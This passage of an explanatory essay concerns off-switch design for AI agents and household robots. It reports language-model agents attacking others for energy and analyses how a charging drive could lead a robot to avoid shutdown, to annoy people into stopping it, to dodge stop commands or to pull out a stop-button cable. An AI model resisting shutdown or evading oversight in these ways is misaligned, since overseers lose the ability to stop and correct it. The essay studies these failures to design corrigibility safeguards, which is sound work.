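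GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials per condition, so these differences are uncertain. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a language model will ignore its own survival just because nobody mentioned it.

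In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route crossed lethal poison, three of those seven complied in only 33% of trials, one in 83% and three in every trial. The refusals may not show a survival instinct, because a dead agent can't bring back the treasure. Letting the agent complete the task just before it died would help separate a survival instinct from the aim of finishing the task.

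All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A household robot also has safer ways to get energy than killing. But if a robot and an oxygen machine shared the only socket in a room, a strong need for charge could give the robot a reason to unplug the machine. The robot's designer should rule that out with a limit that a low battery can't override.

A drive to keep going can also arise from selection. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) simulated a body in a dish whose controllers had no stated goal. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a slightly altered copy of a surviving one replaced it. In a world where the controllers had to use local sensing, the share of time they spent near food rose from 3% to 68–86%.

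In an easier world, selection favoured controllers that worked in a way Shkolnikov hadn't intended. They pushed the body steadily backwards, which kept it near the food without any steering by its sensors. Similarly, if a maker of household robots copied settings from the units that stayed on longest, it might favour robots that parked with their off switches against the wall, even though nobody had programmed a need to survive.

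### Charging needs that lapse on command

A need for charge is much weaker than a general need to survive. At 80% battery, the household robot's drive is zero whether it is on or off, so its need for charge gives it no reason to resist being switched off. At 20%, its charge is 0.1 below the set point, and being switched off would prevent it from charging.

How much this matters depends on the reward. If the robot's reward equals the fall in its drive, it loses only 0.1 points by missing the charge. But if it loses points equal to the shortfall every second, including while it is off, it loses $0.1 \times 28{,}800 = 2{,}880$ points over eight hours at 20%. It would lose only about 29 points if it first drove to the charger for a minute and charged to 30%. The robot would therefore have a strong reason to keep away from anyone who wanted to switch it off before it had charged.

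Testing the off switch only on a charged robot would miss this. Butter-Bench tested a robot's restraint when its battery was low, and off-switch tests should also include a low battery.

The designer can instead make the need *lapse* on a stop command, so that the shortfall no longer counts. The robot at 20% charge then has no reason to continue to the charger after the command. However, if the robot is rewarded for reducing its drive, a stop command that takes the drive from 0.1 to zero earns it a reward of 0.1, and it might learn to annoy people into stopping it. The designer therefore has to avoid counting that drop as reward.

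Even then, the robot loses the 0.1 it would have earned by charging. It won't resist after the command, but if it plans ahead, it might avoid hearing the command, for example by leaving the room when its owner walks towards it. The designer could give the robot the reward it would have expected without the command, so that it neither gains nor loses by hearing it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work by Soares and others that used this kind of indifference. An indifferent robot, however, has no reason to keep its switch working. If the cable to a wall-mounted stop button lay across the robot's path, the robot might pull it out to save a second. A separate need to keep the switch working could help, but the robot shouldn't be able to satisfy that need by stopping people from using the switch.

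Learning can also lead a robot to resist being stopped. Suppose someone stops the robot whenever it goes near the stairs. It may learn to avoid the person instead of the stairs, because it gets less reward when that person is around. Orseau and Armstrong, cited by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed in 2016 that some learning methods can avoid this problem. These methods estimate what each action would be worth if the robot then followed its own best policy, so interruptions don't distort what it learns, as long as they aren't too frequent.

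The robot must still have a switch that cuts the motors through a separate controller. Its drives may give it a reason to stay out of reach of that switch, so its need to charge has to lapse as well.

Not every command should suspend the robot's need to charge. If the user says "stop tidying", she probably wants the robot to drop the mission but still charge. If she says "stop" or presses the button, the robot should stay where it is, even with a low battery. It could go to sleep and ask permission to charge, but if nobody answered, someone might have to push it to the charger in the morning.

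The need to avoid hurting people should stay active after either command, because the robot may have to release someone or sit down before it stops. These movements should be short and fixed in advance, so that the robot can't use them to continue its task.
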